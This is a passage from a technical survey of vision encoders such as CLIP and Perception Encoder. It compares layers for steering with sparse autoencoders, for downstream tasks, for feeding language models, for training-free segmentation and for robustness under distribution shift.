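An edit can miss part of a cue if the SAE has no feature for that part, which leaves it in the reconstruction error ε. Discarding ε removes it, but may also remove information that CLIP needs. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues tested this on the class token of ViT-B/32 in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025). The original CLIP scored 56.64% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, while three versions that used only the reconstruction scored between 30.56% and 39.49%. Using the reconstruction doesn't always hurt performance. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit with SAEs for every layer of CLIP's ViT-B, reports cases where inserting a reconstruction lowered the model's loss.

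The same SAE settings can raise CLIP's loss more at one layer than at another. When Joseph and colleagues replaced layer 1's MLP output with its SAE reconstruction, the loss rose from 3.41 to 4.52. With the same sparsity penalty, doing this at any other layer from 0 to 5 raised the loss by at most 0.13. A layer can therefore look like a bad place to steer only because the SAE reconstructs its output poorly.

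Sparser features are usually easier to interpret but rebuild less of the vector. Pach and colleagues varied the number of active features, k, after CLIP's final projection:

| k | Variance explained | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

They chose 20. They also compared ordinary top-k SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which must rebuild the vector from small groups of features as well as from the whole dictionary. The Matryoshka SAEs' best features were usually more consistent, but these SAEs explained 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variance than top-k SAEs with dictionaries of the same size. Larger dictionaries contained a greater number of highly consistent features, but average consistency fell beyond a certain size.

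The SAE features that best reconstruct a vector aren't always the ones that matter for a task. If the task is to identify birds, an SAE may still devote many features to the background because backgrounds vary a lot. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a related problem in a model that generates images from CLIP vectors. Steering with ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisier images than steering with features from the paper's modified SAE. Steering may also require more than one feature. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changed a bird's neck from brown to spotted grey in DINOv3, a vision model trained without captions, but its edits to the class token became stable only with at least 128 contributing features.

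### Amplifying every feature and steering several layers

Chatzoudis and colleagues also steered CLIP without choosing individual features. Their method multiplies all the active features of the class token by the same factor and needs no labels. If b is the average vector and the SAE reconstructs perfectly, the result is

x′ = x + α(x − b),

followed by rescaling to the original length. This exaggerates whatever makes an image different from the average. On CIFAR-100, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 63.96% without steering and 68.08% with it. The gain on Tiny-ImageNet was smaller, at 1.8 points.

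Under this formula, a perfect SAE would add nothing, because subtracting an average doesn't require an SAE. The result is therefore better evidence about this kind of amplification than about individual features.

Another option is to edit several layers at once, which helped in the language-model part of a medical vision-language model. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) steered layers 8, 16, 20 and 24 of 36 and found that steering all four worked better than steering any one of them or a smaller subset. It avoided the first layers because the SAEs reconstructed them poorly, and the last ones because their activations were very large. In Qwen3-VL-8B, another vision-language model, *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the best balance between higher accuracy and unwanted changes to the output at layer 21 of 36, where a linear probe was also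 most accurate. In both models, these layers come after a separate vision encoder, so the layer numbers don't carry over to CLIP.

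## Perception Encoder: the best layer is often not the last

Many users of CLIP-style encoders only need good features to pass to a detector, a tracker or a language model, and never edit them. Bolya and colleagues at Meta tested which layers of Perception Encoder produce the best features. They trained the encoder to match images with captions on 5.4 billion pairs, then refined it on 22 million captioned videos. The largest version has 50 blocks and 1.9 billion parameters, and it divides a 448 × 448 pixel image into 1,024 patches.

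The encoder's final output is very good at the task it was trained for, with a zero-shot accuracy of 85.4% on ImageNet, slightly above the 85.0% of a large SigLIP2 model. For most other tasks an earlier layer works better, and which layer is best depends on the task.

### One encoder, several best layers

Bolya and colleagues froze the encoder and tested its layers one at a time. For classification, they trained a small attention block on each layer's features. For detection and depth, they trained standard decoders. For questions about images and for grounding, which means locating an object from a description, they trained a language model to use the features. Tracking required no training. They matched each patch of a new video frame to the most similar patches in the previous seven frames and copied those patches' object labels.

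The best layers, counted from 1, were:

| Task | Best layer of 50 |
|---|---|
| Tracking objects through a video | 32 |
| Estimating depth | 39 |
| Detecting objects | about 40 |
| Segmentation | 44 |
| Answering questions about images | 47 |

Performance peaks at earlier layers for tasks that depend on exact position than for tasks that depend on meaning. Small differences in the table don't matter much, since the depth results were noisy and the detection figure is approximate. In almost every task, performance fell quickly after the peak, though it fell less for tasks closer to matching images with captions. For grounding, performance at the last layer was extremely poor.

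The Perception Encoder paper runs the same tests on AIMv2, which learns by generating captions, and on DINOv2, which learns without captions. The table also includes OpenAI's original CLIP. For each model, it gives the best layer's score, then the last layer's, with the best layer's position in brackets. Higher is better except for depth error.

| Encoder | Tracking | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error |
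|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 39.4, 37.1 (17 of 24) | 39.4, 38.3 (19 of 24) | 0.366, 0.397 (19 of 24) |
| Perception Encoder | 56.8, 42.8 (32 of 50) | 41.5, 38.6 (44 of 50) | 0.249, 0.309 (39 of 50) |
| AIMv2-3B | 54.7, 29.3 (13 of 24) | 41.6, 31.9 (20 of 24) | 0.311, 0.326 (16 of 24) |
| DINOv2-g | 58.5, 58.5 (40 of 40) | 48.7, 48.4 (37 of 40) | 0.279, 0.290 (27 of 40) |

Perception Encoder's last layer is far behind DINOv2 at tracking, but its best layer is less than two points behind and is better than DINOv2 at depth estimation. Bolya and colleagues conclude that the model's intermediate layers rival AIMv2 on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial ones, but on segmentation even the best layer is seven points behind DINOv2.

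Performance also declines in the late layers of encoders trained without a contrastive objective. AIMv2's tracking score falls by nearly half between layer 13 and the last layer, and DINOv2's performance declines towards the last layer when a language model uses its features to answer questions. Each encoder tends to decline least on tasks that resemble its training.

### What a language model loses at layer 50

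The sweep used a frozen encoder, so further training might have repaired the last layers. To test this, Bolya and colleagues connected a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters to layer 41, 47 or 50, and trained the encoder along with the connection.

| Layer | Average | Text, charts and documents | Captions | General questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 76.9 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
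| 47 | 78.1 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 | 75.9 | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

The average weights the four categories equally, and caption scores can exceed 100. Layer 47 scores 2.2 points higher than layer 50 on average, entirely because it is better at reading text, charts and documents. Its 9.3-point lead in that category adds 2.3 points to the average, and the differences in the other three nearly cancel out. Caption scores are slightly higher at layer 50, as one would expect from an encoder trained on captions.

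Layer 41 is almost as good as layer 47 for reading text in images, but worse for captions and general questions. The blocks between them therefore seem to add meaning without losing the detail needed to read text, while the last three blocks lose that detail. Only three layers were tested, so a layer near 47 could be better.

### Why the last layers behave like a decoder

Bolya and colleagues explain the late decline by comparing the last layers to a decoder. In their account, the network first builds features that are useful for many tasks. Its last blocks then turn these into the single vector that the loss compares with the caption, so the output doesn't expose the general features.

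Perception Encoder tested a series of 24-block ViT-L/14 models. It started from an ordinary CLIP recipe, made eight cumulative changes to it, and measured object detection from every second layer of each model. Over the eight changes, detection at the best layer rose by almost 10 points, while detection at the last layer stopped improving after the first change. In the final model, the best layer was six blocks before the end, so the paper describes the last six blocks as the decoder.

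Two changes moved the best layer deeper:

- **Progressive resolution** starts training on small images and enlarges them in stages, first from 98 to 154 and then to 224 pixels. It also considerably improved the best layer's detection score. Bolya and colleagues suggest that CLIP may otherwise store whole-image information at fixed patch positions, which is harder when the grid of patches keeps changing.
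- **Attention pooling**, the final block that builds Perception Encoder's image vector, changed the whole shape of the curve across layers, while most other changes only raised or lowered it.

Attention pooling may have this effect because it does some of the decoding. If a separate block assembles the image vector, the ordinary blocks can keep general features through more layers. This explanation would fit the decoder account, but the experiments don't test it directly.

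Two other changes raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet without improving the detection features. Doubling the batch size to about 64,000 added 0.6 points, and a different optimiser with a higher learning rate added 0.4. Beyond some point, fitting the contrastive loss better may therefore improve only the decoder. Each change in the study was added to the previous ones, so its effect could depend on them.

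With the improved recipe, detection at the best layer kept improving as models grew, up to the 50-block model, while detection at the last layer stagnated. Someone who tested only the last layer would therefore conclude that larger contrastive models bring little benefit for detection. With the ordinary recipe, even the best layer stopped improving at ViT-L size.

### What happens to the patch tokens after layer 32

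Bolya and colleagues looked at the attention maps of the 50-block model from layers 30 to 34 to find out why tracking peaks at layer 32. Up to layer 32, each patch attended mainly to its surroundings. At layer 33, several background patches abruptly became "global tokens", which every other token attended to. The researchers therefore call layers 33 to 50 a decoder for global information.

This explains the tracking result well. Tracking matches patches by similarity, so a patch on a dog's ear has to resemble the same ear in the next frame. If a patch of sky starts to hold information about the whole image, its vector no longer describes the sky there, and patches that hold the same global information may become harder to tell apart. Detection and depth use trained decoders, which can use global information and ignore what they don't need. By the last layer, the features still represent the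 main objects but have lost much of their spatial coherence.

Li and colleagues saw something similar in CLIP's ViT-L, where the class token's attention moves to a few background patches just after the midpoint. *SPIDER* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this from 100 images. In a 24-layer CLIP, the quarter of patches with the most attention covered key objects best at layer 12, at 29.65% coverage, compared with 11.28% at layer 1 and 15.83% at layer 24. *SPIDER* uses features from both a middle layer and the last one to decide which patches a language model can do without.

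Where the "decoder" begins depends on the measurement. In the 50-block model, it begins after layer 32 judged by attention, around layer 40 by detection and at layer 47 by question answering. Useful semantic features continue to develop well inside this supposed decoder. The change is probably a gradual trade, in which exact position is lost first and small print last.

The attention maps show only that global tokens appear at the depth where tracking starts to decline. A stronger test of whether they cause the decline would block attention to them from layer 33 onwards and check whether later layers still track well.

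### Alignment tuning moves the best layer

If the last layers are poor only because of the training objective, further training with a different objective should improve them. Bolya and colleagues call this alignment tuning, and made one version for language models and another for spatial tasks.

For the language version, the Perception Encoder paper discarded the last three blocks and connected layer 47 to a language model with 3 billion parameters. It first trained only the connection, on a million images with text. It then trained everything to predict the next word of the text, on 70 million examples that included photographs, documents and videos. When it tested each layer of the resulting encoder with a new language model, the last layer was now the best in every category.

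The tuned encoder also did better than the best layer of the original. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, it averaged 72.4 on text, charts and documents, compared with 60.8 for the original. Much of this gain is probably new learning, because the training included many documents. The improvement in grounding, from 66.6 to 71.3, is better evidence that tuning moved existing features, because the alignment data contained no grounding examples.

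The spatial version keeps all 50 blocks. The training has two goals:

1. The last layer has to reproduce the features that the original, frozen encoder had at layer 41. The new encoder sees only a quarter of the patches, which prevents it from simply copying.
2. Pairs of patches have to be as similar as they are according to SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. SAM receives a grid of 1,024 points and predicts an object mask for each, so two patches of the same cat get similar values.

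The loss for the second goal is

L = (1/n²) Σ (Sᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)²,

where n is the number of patches, Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between patches i and j in the encoder's last layer, and Tᵢⱼ is their similarity in SAM's masks.

Using only layer 41 as the target worked well for detection, depth and segmentation but not for tracking. Using only SAM's masks greatly improved tracking and made everything else worse at the last layer, because masks show where objects are but say little about what they are. The combination did well on all four:

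| Task | Original, best layer | Original, last layer | Spatially tuned, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 56.8 | 42.8 | 61.5 |
| Segmentation mIoU | 41.5 | 38.6 | 48.9 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.249 | 0.309 | 0.275 |

In the tuned model, tracking peaks at layer 50 instead of 32, and segmentation at 49 instead of 44. The architecture is the same and the tuned model started from the original weights, so the best layer depends on what the output is trained to do, not just on the architecture. BEiT's late reversal in the clustering tests by Walmer and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

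After tuning, tracking and segmentation were better than at any layer of the original model, so tuning did more than move features. For depth estimation, the original's layer 39 is still better than the tuned model's output, so someone with the original encoder may not need the tuned one for that task.

The large differences between layers appear mainly when the encoder stays frozen, so the choice of layer matters less when a user can train the whole encoder. After full fine-tuning for object detection on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the original encoder scored 57.0 and the spatially tuned version 57.8.

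### Which CLIP layer to give a language model

Most language models that accept images receive patch tokens from a single late layer. The LLaVA family uses the penultimate layer of CLIP (layer 23 of 24, counting from 1). InternVL, another such family, uses either the last layer or the fourth from the end, depending on the version (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*).

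One reason to avoid CLIP's last layer is that the model discards that layer's patch tokens, so nothing in training makes them useful. Patch tokens from one layer earlier still affect the output, because the class token can attend to them in the last block. Chen and colleagues give the related explanation that matching images to captions specialises the last layer and suppresses local detail.

They tested the convention by training a separate model for each of the 24 layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14, using a small 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The table shows results for some of the layers. OCRBench and TextVQA test reading, CV-Bench tests counting and spatial relations, and POPE tests whether the model can tell if an object is present. OCRBench is scored out of 1,000 and the others in percent.

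| Layer (from 1) | OCRBench | TextVQA | CV-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 8.10 | 42.69 | 72.33 |
| 12 | 70 | 16.58 | 41.81 | 80.63 |
| 18 | 200 | 31.44 | 47.29 | 84.26 |
| 19 | 121 | 18.27 | 45.69 | 81.47 |
| 20 | 211 | 32.05 | 47.29 | 84.76 |
| 23 | 233 | 33.73 | 44.26 | 84.00 |
| 24 | 197 | 30.63 | 46.68 | 83.65 |

Reading text is nearly impossible from the first 11 layers, improves quickly from layer 12, and is best at layer 23. Layers 18 and 20 are three points better than layer 23 at counting and spatial relations. For detecting whether an object is present, layers 18 onwards differ little, except for dips at layers 19 and 21.

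Those dips suggest that the results are noisy. Layer 19 scores far below both its neighbours in reading, although its features should be similar to theirs, so the training run for that layer probably went badly. A three-point advantage from one run per layer is therefore weak evidence, and on CV-Bench even the last layer beats the penultimate one.

More training data also reduced the advantage of the middle layers. Layer 18's lead over layer 23 on CV-Bench fell from 3.0 points with 665,000 training examples to 0.6 points with a million, which included extra examples of counting and spatial relations. Layer 23 seems to contain most of the same information in a form that takes more examples to use.

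*Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared layers in two trained video-language models, one with a 24-layer CLIP encoder and one with a 27-layer SigLIP encoder. It changed which layer supplies the visual tokens, without retraining anything. Both models normally use the penultimate layer. The table gives accuracy in percent for that layer and for the best one, with the best layer's position in the encoder in brackets.

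| Task | CLIP, layer 23 | CLIP, best | SigLIP, layer 26 | SigLIP, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 59.63 | 59.63 (23) | 87.62 | 88.90 (27) |
| Object present or not | 79.80 | 80.53 (22) | 86.60 | 87.00 (27) |
| Counting and relations | 49.86 | 53.20 (20) | 68.50 | 70.20 (27) |
| Depth and distance | 57.33 | 58.83 (21) | 82.00 | 83.17 (27) |
| General reasoning | 32.40 | 33.00 (21) | 57.20 | 58.07 (27) |
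| Actions in video | 32.00 | 33.00 (22) | 59.50 | 61.00 (25) |
| Direction of gaze in video | 36.40 | 37.00 (21) | 56.00 | 57.70 (23) |

Another layer scored higher than the default in 13 of 14 cases. That count exaggerates the problem, because the best of more than 20 noisy scores will usually beat the score of any one layer chosen in advance. CLIP's gain on video actions, for example, is five questions out of 500. The 3.3-point gain on counting and relations is more convincing, especially because Chen and colleagues also found layer 20 better than layer 23 on that benchmark. The tests also favored the default layer, because the language models had learned to use it.

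SigLIP's last layer was best on all five image tasks. Unlike CLIP, SigLIP pools over its patch tokens after the last block, so training shapes them, which may be why its last layer did so well. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, since Perception Encoder also pools, yet its layer 47 works much better than layer 50 for reading text. But in the tests by Bolya and colleagues, SigLIP's best layer for tracking was layer 16 of 27.

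Liu and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to find a good layer than testing them all. They average the patch tokens of each image, compare the resulting vectors for 100 unlabelled images, and compute

H = −Σ λⱼ log λⱼ / log min(N, d),

where N is the number of images, d is the length of the vectors, and each λⱼ is the share of the variation along one direction. H is close to 1 if the images differ in many ways and close to 0 if they differ in only one.

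For SigLIP, the three layers with the highest H included the best layer on all seven tasks. The last three layers included it on six, so H adds little there. For CLIP, the three layers with the highest H included the best layer on only two of seven tasks. On the gaze task, the layer with the highest H scored 26.5%, almost ten points below the default. H may help exclude weak early layers, but it can't replace testing the candidates.

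### Combining layers

A language model can also receive the outputs of several layers at once. Chen and colleagues concatenated each patch's vectors from layers 3, 18 and 23, which made each token's vector longer without adding tokens. This outperformed layer 23 alone on nine of ten benchmarks, raising OCRBench from 233 to 265 and TextVQA from 33.73% to 37.70%. Most of the benefit came from layer 18, since layers 18 and 23 without layer 3 scored 273 on OCRBench and 37.66% on TextVQA.

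*TGIF* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small network that reads the question and gives each layer l a weight w_l. The language model then receives the weighted sum of the layers' patch features, F = Σ w_l F_l. Adding this to LLaVA-1.5 raised accuracy on POPE from 81.04% to 87.91%. Two methods that combine layers in a fixed way reached 86.60% and 86.30%, so most of the gain comes from using several layers, and adapting to the question adds only 1.3 to 1.6 points. On TextVQA, one of the fixed methods was slightly better than *TGIF*.

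The learned weights favoured middle and late layers for general questions and for reading. Questions about whether an object is present gave more weight to early layers, which Lin and colleagues attribute to their edges and spatial detail. Early layers may help in this way when they supplement later ones, but on their own they were the worst at this task in tests by Chen and colleagues. Some of the weight on early layers may also come from a training term that rewards using all layers equally on average.

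Reading from a better layer won't fix every error, because the language model may not use what the encoder provides. Lim and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT whether a cup stood on a surface or on a hand, and it wrongly answered that it was on the surface, although the encoder's features for knitted gloves were active at the hand's position. When they changed the question to mention a hand with a mitten, the model answered correctly from the same layer.

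## Segmentation without training: text alignment against spatial detail

Open-vocabulary segmentation without training labels every pixel of an image with a name from a list the user chooses, such as "horse", "fence" and "grass", while CLIP's weights stay frozen. This is a harder test of CLIP's patch tokens than giving them to a language model, which learns during training how to use them, because segmentation compares the tokens with words directly.

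The simplest method classifies each patch zero-shot, as if it were a whole image. It applies CLIP's final normalisation and projection to every patch token instead of the class token, gives each patch the class name whose text embedding is most similar, and upsamples the grid of labels to the size of the image. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and ground truth overlap by the area that either covers, for each class, and averages the results.

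Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, looked for the layers where this goes wrong. They report very low scores for the simple method, averaging 11.6% across eight benchmarks for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and only 6.4% for the larger ViT-L/14.

### Two measures for every layer

The labels can be wrong because the embeddings of the horse and fence patches are too similar to tell apart, or because they are distinct but far from the embeddings of the right words. Zhou and colleagues measured how separable the patches were and how well they matched the words at every layer except the last, using 1,000 labelled pictures from each of four datasets.

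Their first measure, visual discriminability, uses no text. It takes pairs of patches and tests whether cosine similarity reveals which pairs belong to the same class. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability

P(cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) > cos(xₚ, x_q)),

where patches i and j share a class and patches p and q don't. A score of 0.5 is chance. Suppose two horse-horse pairs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and two horse-fence pairs have 0.7 and 0.3. The same-class pair is more similar in three of the four comparisons, so the score is 0.75.

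The second measure, semantic alignment, is the share of patches whose closest class name is correct. To map patches from an earlier layer into the joint image-text space, Zhou and colleagues pass them through a reduced version of the last layer, in which each patch attends only to itself and the MLP and residual connection are removed.

The pairwise test comes from *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which had already found that patches can have one of the two properties without the other. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 labelled kinds of object, text matching labelled 52.49% of patches correctly in ViT-B/16 and 27.91% in ViT-L/14. Yet CLIP's patches did better than DINO's on the pairwise test. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a new mapping from patches to text on captioned images, accuracy rose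 to 96.51% and 95.33% respectively. CLIP's patches therefore seem to contain most of the class information already, but CLIP's own projection doesn't match it to words.

### Where the two measures diverge

In both encoders, discriminability rises through the early layers and later falls sharply, across layers 10 and 11 of 12 in ViT-B/16 and layers 17 to 23 of 24 in ViT-L/14 (counting from 1). Text alignment rises quickly at first and then levels off, so it improves little in the late layers, while the features become much worse at distinguishing objects.

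By the second-to-last layer, discriminability on Pascal VOC is 0.756 in ViT-B/16 and 0.708 in ViT-L/14. On ADE20K, a more varied set of scenes, it is 0.721 and 0.638. The larger model scores lower on both datasets, perhaps because its discriminability declines over seven layers instead of two.

Like the logit lens, the text measure favours late layers, because the last layer was trained to process the output of the layer just before it. The rise in text alignment could therefore partly reflect how well each layer's output suits the last layer.

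*Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) avoids this by training a new classifier at each layer. The experiment used a CLIP-style ViT-H with about a billion parameters and two kinds of image: photographs of objects, and pictures of the objects' names in various fonts. Classifiers trained and tested on photographs began to improve steeply at 0.4 of the model's depth, and those trained and tested on written words at 0.6. Classifiers trained on one kind and tested on the other improved noticeably only after 0.9. The written words pass through the image encoder, so the result doesn't directly measure alignment with CLIP's text encoder, but it shows the same order, in which the model recognises objects first and connects them to words much later.

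A layer can therefore be "semantic" in at least two senses. It can separate patches by meaning, so that two patches of horse resemble each other more than they resemble a patch of fence. This property peaks well before the end of the network. A layer can also match patches to words, so that the horse patches lie close to the text embedding of "horse", and this match is strongest near the end.

Even in the last block, text alignment depends on which vector one reads. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) averaged the patch vectors inside the true box around each object and chose the class name closest to that average. The table gives accuracy in percent for several vectors from this block.

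| Vector read | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch token entering the block | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Attention output for the patch | 35.7 | 37.9 |
| Attention output plus residual stream | 15.1 | 9.9 |
| Patch token leaving the block | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| What attention copies from the patch to the class token | 43.1 | 47.1 |

Adding the residual stream back removes more than half of the accuracy. The best vector is the patch's contribution to the class token, the only one of the five that directly forms part of CLIP's output. This fits the training loss, which compares only the final image vector with text. The attention output in the last layer is therefore aligned with text, but the patch tokens mostly are not.

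### Patches that attract all the attention

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the late decline to a few abnormal tokens that make the other patches more alike. These tokens, which resemble the global tokens in Perception Encoder, appear in the middle layers and stay in the same positions. Their vectors are long and dominated by a few very large entries, and their cosine similarity to one another exceeds 0.98, even across images. Vectors this similar can carry little information about any particular image, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that the tokens act mainly as a constant offset that helps match images to text.

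Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, found the same kind of token in layers 7 to 12 of a 12-layer CLIP, but not in layers 1 and 2. The large values were in the same few entries of the vector on three datasets. Replacing each token with the average of its neighbourhood raised mean mIoU on four benchmarks from 32.1% to 34.2%. Blocking the tokens reduced it to 1.4%, so the later layers evidently depend on them.

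### Recovering the lost detail

The method of Zhou and colleagues, LHT-CLIP, changes how the frozen encoder processes the picture:

1. In the layers where discriminability falls, it gives more weight to the residual stream and less to what each step adds. Attention becomes z′ = (1 + α)z + (1 − α)Attention(LN(z)), and the MLP step changes in the same way. With α = 0.1, each new addition counts 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, as much as before relative to the existing stream.
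2. At the second-to-last layer, it finds abnormal tokens and replaces each with the average of its normal neighbours. It finds them with the Hoyer score, H = (√D − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√D − 1), where D is the vector's length, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is its ordinary length. The score is 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (2, 0, 0, 0). The cutoff is 0.5 in ViT-B/16 and 0.4 in ViT-L/14.
3. It takes the attention heads whose outputs best separate objects, 10 in ViT-B/16 and 30 in ViT-L/14, and averages their outputs. Patches with a similarity of at least 0.7 in this average then share their second-to-last-layer features, while other pairs have no influence on each other.
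4. A modified last layer turns the result into vectors that the program compares with the class names.

The selected heads are in layers 4 to 9 of ViT-B/16 and layers 2 to 16 of ViT-L/14, all before the decline. The method therefore uses earlier layers to group patches and the end of the network to label them.

Step 4 can use any existing method that changes only the last layer. One is ClearCLIP, which lets patches attend to others with similar queries and removes the last MLP and residual connection. The table shows mIoU in percent for ClearCLIP alone and with the first three steps added.

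| Benchmark | ViT-B/16, alone | ViT-B/16, with LHT-CLIP | ViT-L/14, alone | ViT-L/14, with LHT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 20 classes | 82.3 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 85.9 |
| Pascal Context, 59 classes | 35.8 | 38.8 | 29.6 | 39.0 |
| Cityscapes | 32.8 | 37.8 | 27.9 | 40.5 |
| ADE20K | 17.3 | 19.2 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| COCO-Stuff | 24.0 | 25.8 | 19.9 | 26.1 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 39.2 | 42.7 | 34.9 | 42.7 |

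The larger encoder, ViT-L/14, gains more than twice as much as the smaller one and catches up with it. Its discriminability on Pascal VOC also rises from 0.708 to 0.846, slightly above the smaller model's 0.832. ViT-L/14 had learned the difference between objects, since its earlier layers supply enough information to restore it.

The network is not trained, but Zhou and colleagues did use labelled training images from Pascal Context, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff to choose the heads and settings. The improvements on Cityscapes are therefore better evidence that these choices carry over to new data.

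Separate tests of the three changes show where the improvement comes from. They used another last-layer method, SCLIP, and averaged mIoU over four benchmarks.

| Change | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| Abnormal tokens replaced | 28.0 | 25.9 |
| Late layers reweighted | 28.1 | 26.8 |
| Patches grouped by selected heads | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| All three | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Grouping patches with earlier heads helps most, especially in the larger model. Replacing abnormal tokens helps least, but this doesn't show how much of the decline they cause, because they are replaced only after they have affected several layers.

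The reweighting results fit the layer measurements well. In ViT-L/14, starting the reweighting at layer 17 gave 26.8%, compared with 25.7% at layer 14 and 26.5% at layer 19. A cruder alternative is to skip late layers by sending the output of layer 19 straight to layer 24. With the other two changes in place, this averaged 40.8% on the eight benchmarks, against 42.7% for the full method. On Pascal VOC with 20 classes, skipping scored 77.3%, below the 80.0% for ClearCLIP alone, so layers 20 to 23 contribute something to naming objects.

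Features can separate classes well and still lose some spatial detail. When Zhou and colleagues used CLIP to estimate depth, reweighting the late layers made five of six measures worse. Two desks at different distances should have similar features for segmentation but different ones for depth estimation.

### Layout from the middle, names from the end

In *Unveiling the Knowledge of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (AAAI 2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues had more explicitly used different layers for different tasks. They applied the pairwise test to patches within one image, using the attention keys at each layer. The score rose and then fell with depth, peaking around layers 8 and 9 of 24 in the ViT-L models. This is much earlier than the decline from layer 17 that Zhou and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different vectors, so the exact peaks aren't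 comparable.

In the last few layers, text alignment fell with distance from the output, dropping sharply at the fourth layer from the end in most models. CLIPSeg therefore builds the last layer's attention from the keys of the best middle layer and takes the content of each patch from the last three layers.

Replacing the last layer's keys with middle-layer keys raised average mIoU on four benchmarks from 24.2% to 29.6% in CLIP's ViT-B and from 26.2% to 32.6% in its ViT-L. Combining content from the last three layers, instead of using the last alone, added only 0.9 points in ViT-B, and going back one layer further brought no more benefit on average. The choice of layer therefore matters more for grouping patches than for labeling them. On nine benchmarks, the full method beat the best earlier method by an average of 3.2 points with ViT-B and 7.8 with ViT-L.

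*ResCLIP* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) borrowed ordinary attention maps instead of keys. On Pascal VOC, its ViT-B/16 method scored 81.5% without borrowed attention, 84.2% with the average attention of layers 2 to 5, 86.0% with layers 6 to 9, and 85.8% with layers 8 to 11. Middle layers are best here too, but layers 8 to 11 do nearly as well, so a user doesn't need to find the exact best range.

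### Other sizes and other CLIP models

Liu, Wang and colleagues found better separation in the middle layers than at the end in all eight models they tested, which were B and L sizes of OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. The gap was largest in the ViT-L models. This agrees with the results for Perception Encoder, where performance on spatial tasks also peaks in earlier layers.

The evidence for SigLIP is less direct. LHT-CLIP raised SigLIP's average on five benchmarks from 22.1% to 26.9% with the same settings as for CLIP. This shows that the method works on SigLIP, but not how the two properties vary by layer. ClearCLIP lowered the same model's average to 2.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changes to the last layer give SigLIP's pooling block inputs it can't handle.

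Larger models often match patches to text less well, but size alone isn't the cause. In *TIPSv2*, the largest model of an earlier family scored 2.6% on ADE20K, while a smaller model trained to imitate it scored 20.8%. The smaller model was trained with a loss on every patch, whereas the larger model's patch loss covered only masked patches. In a separate comparison, adding visible patches to that loss when training the large model raised its score from 3.5% to 17.6%. Poor patch-text alignment therefore depends at least partly on which patches the loss covers, and new encoders may not have this problem.

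CLIP alone is also no longer the strongest choice for someone who mainly needs accurate masks. *Prompt-Calibrated SAM 3 for Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (2026) lists averages of 52.2% and 56.1% on eight sets of aerial and satellite images for training-free methods built on the segmentation model SAM 3, compared with about 41% for the best CLIP-only method.

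## Images unlike the training data: when earlier layers read better

CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, but people also use it on satellite images, tissue samples and noisy video. This difference between training images and later inputs is called a distribution shift. Late layers specialise in the training objective, so features from earlier layers may suit unfamiliar images better. Comparing linear probes across layers is a simple way to check.

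### Where the last blocks fall behind

*Layer by layer, module by module* probes every block of a single 12-block ViT-B with 86 million parameters, trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet-21k. The study includes no CLIP-style model. The probes read the class token on 11 datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flowers, pets, clip art, sketches, and five copies of CIFAR-10's test photographs with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast.

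Accuracy in the last blocks fell further as the distribution shift grew, and the researchers conclude that this shift is the main cause of the drop. Earlier work found the last layer best in most ViTs but tested them only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data.

The researchers had no direct measure of shift, so they ranked the datasets by the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on each one. This ranking partly reflects difficulty, since a dataset of familiar pictures can still be hard if its classes look alike. The damaged copies of CIFAR-10 are better evidence because they show the same ten classes as the originals. However, the probes for the damaged copies had only 8,000 training images, compared with 50,000 for the originals.

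*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a larger follow-up by mostly the same researchers, removes that difference. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on increasingly damaged copies. Across 15 models, the best place to probe moved to earlier layers as the damage increased. Because the probes never saw damaged images in training, this result applies to someone whose camera becomes faulty after the classifier is in use, whereas the original experiment applies to someone who has labelled examples of the unfamiliar images.

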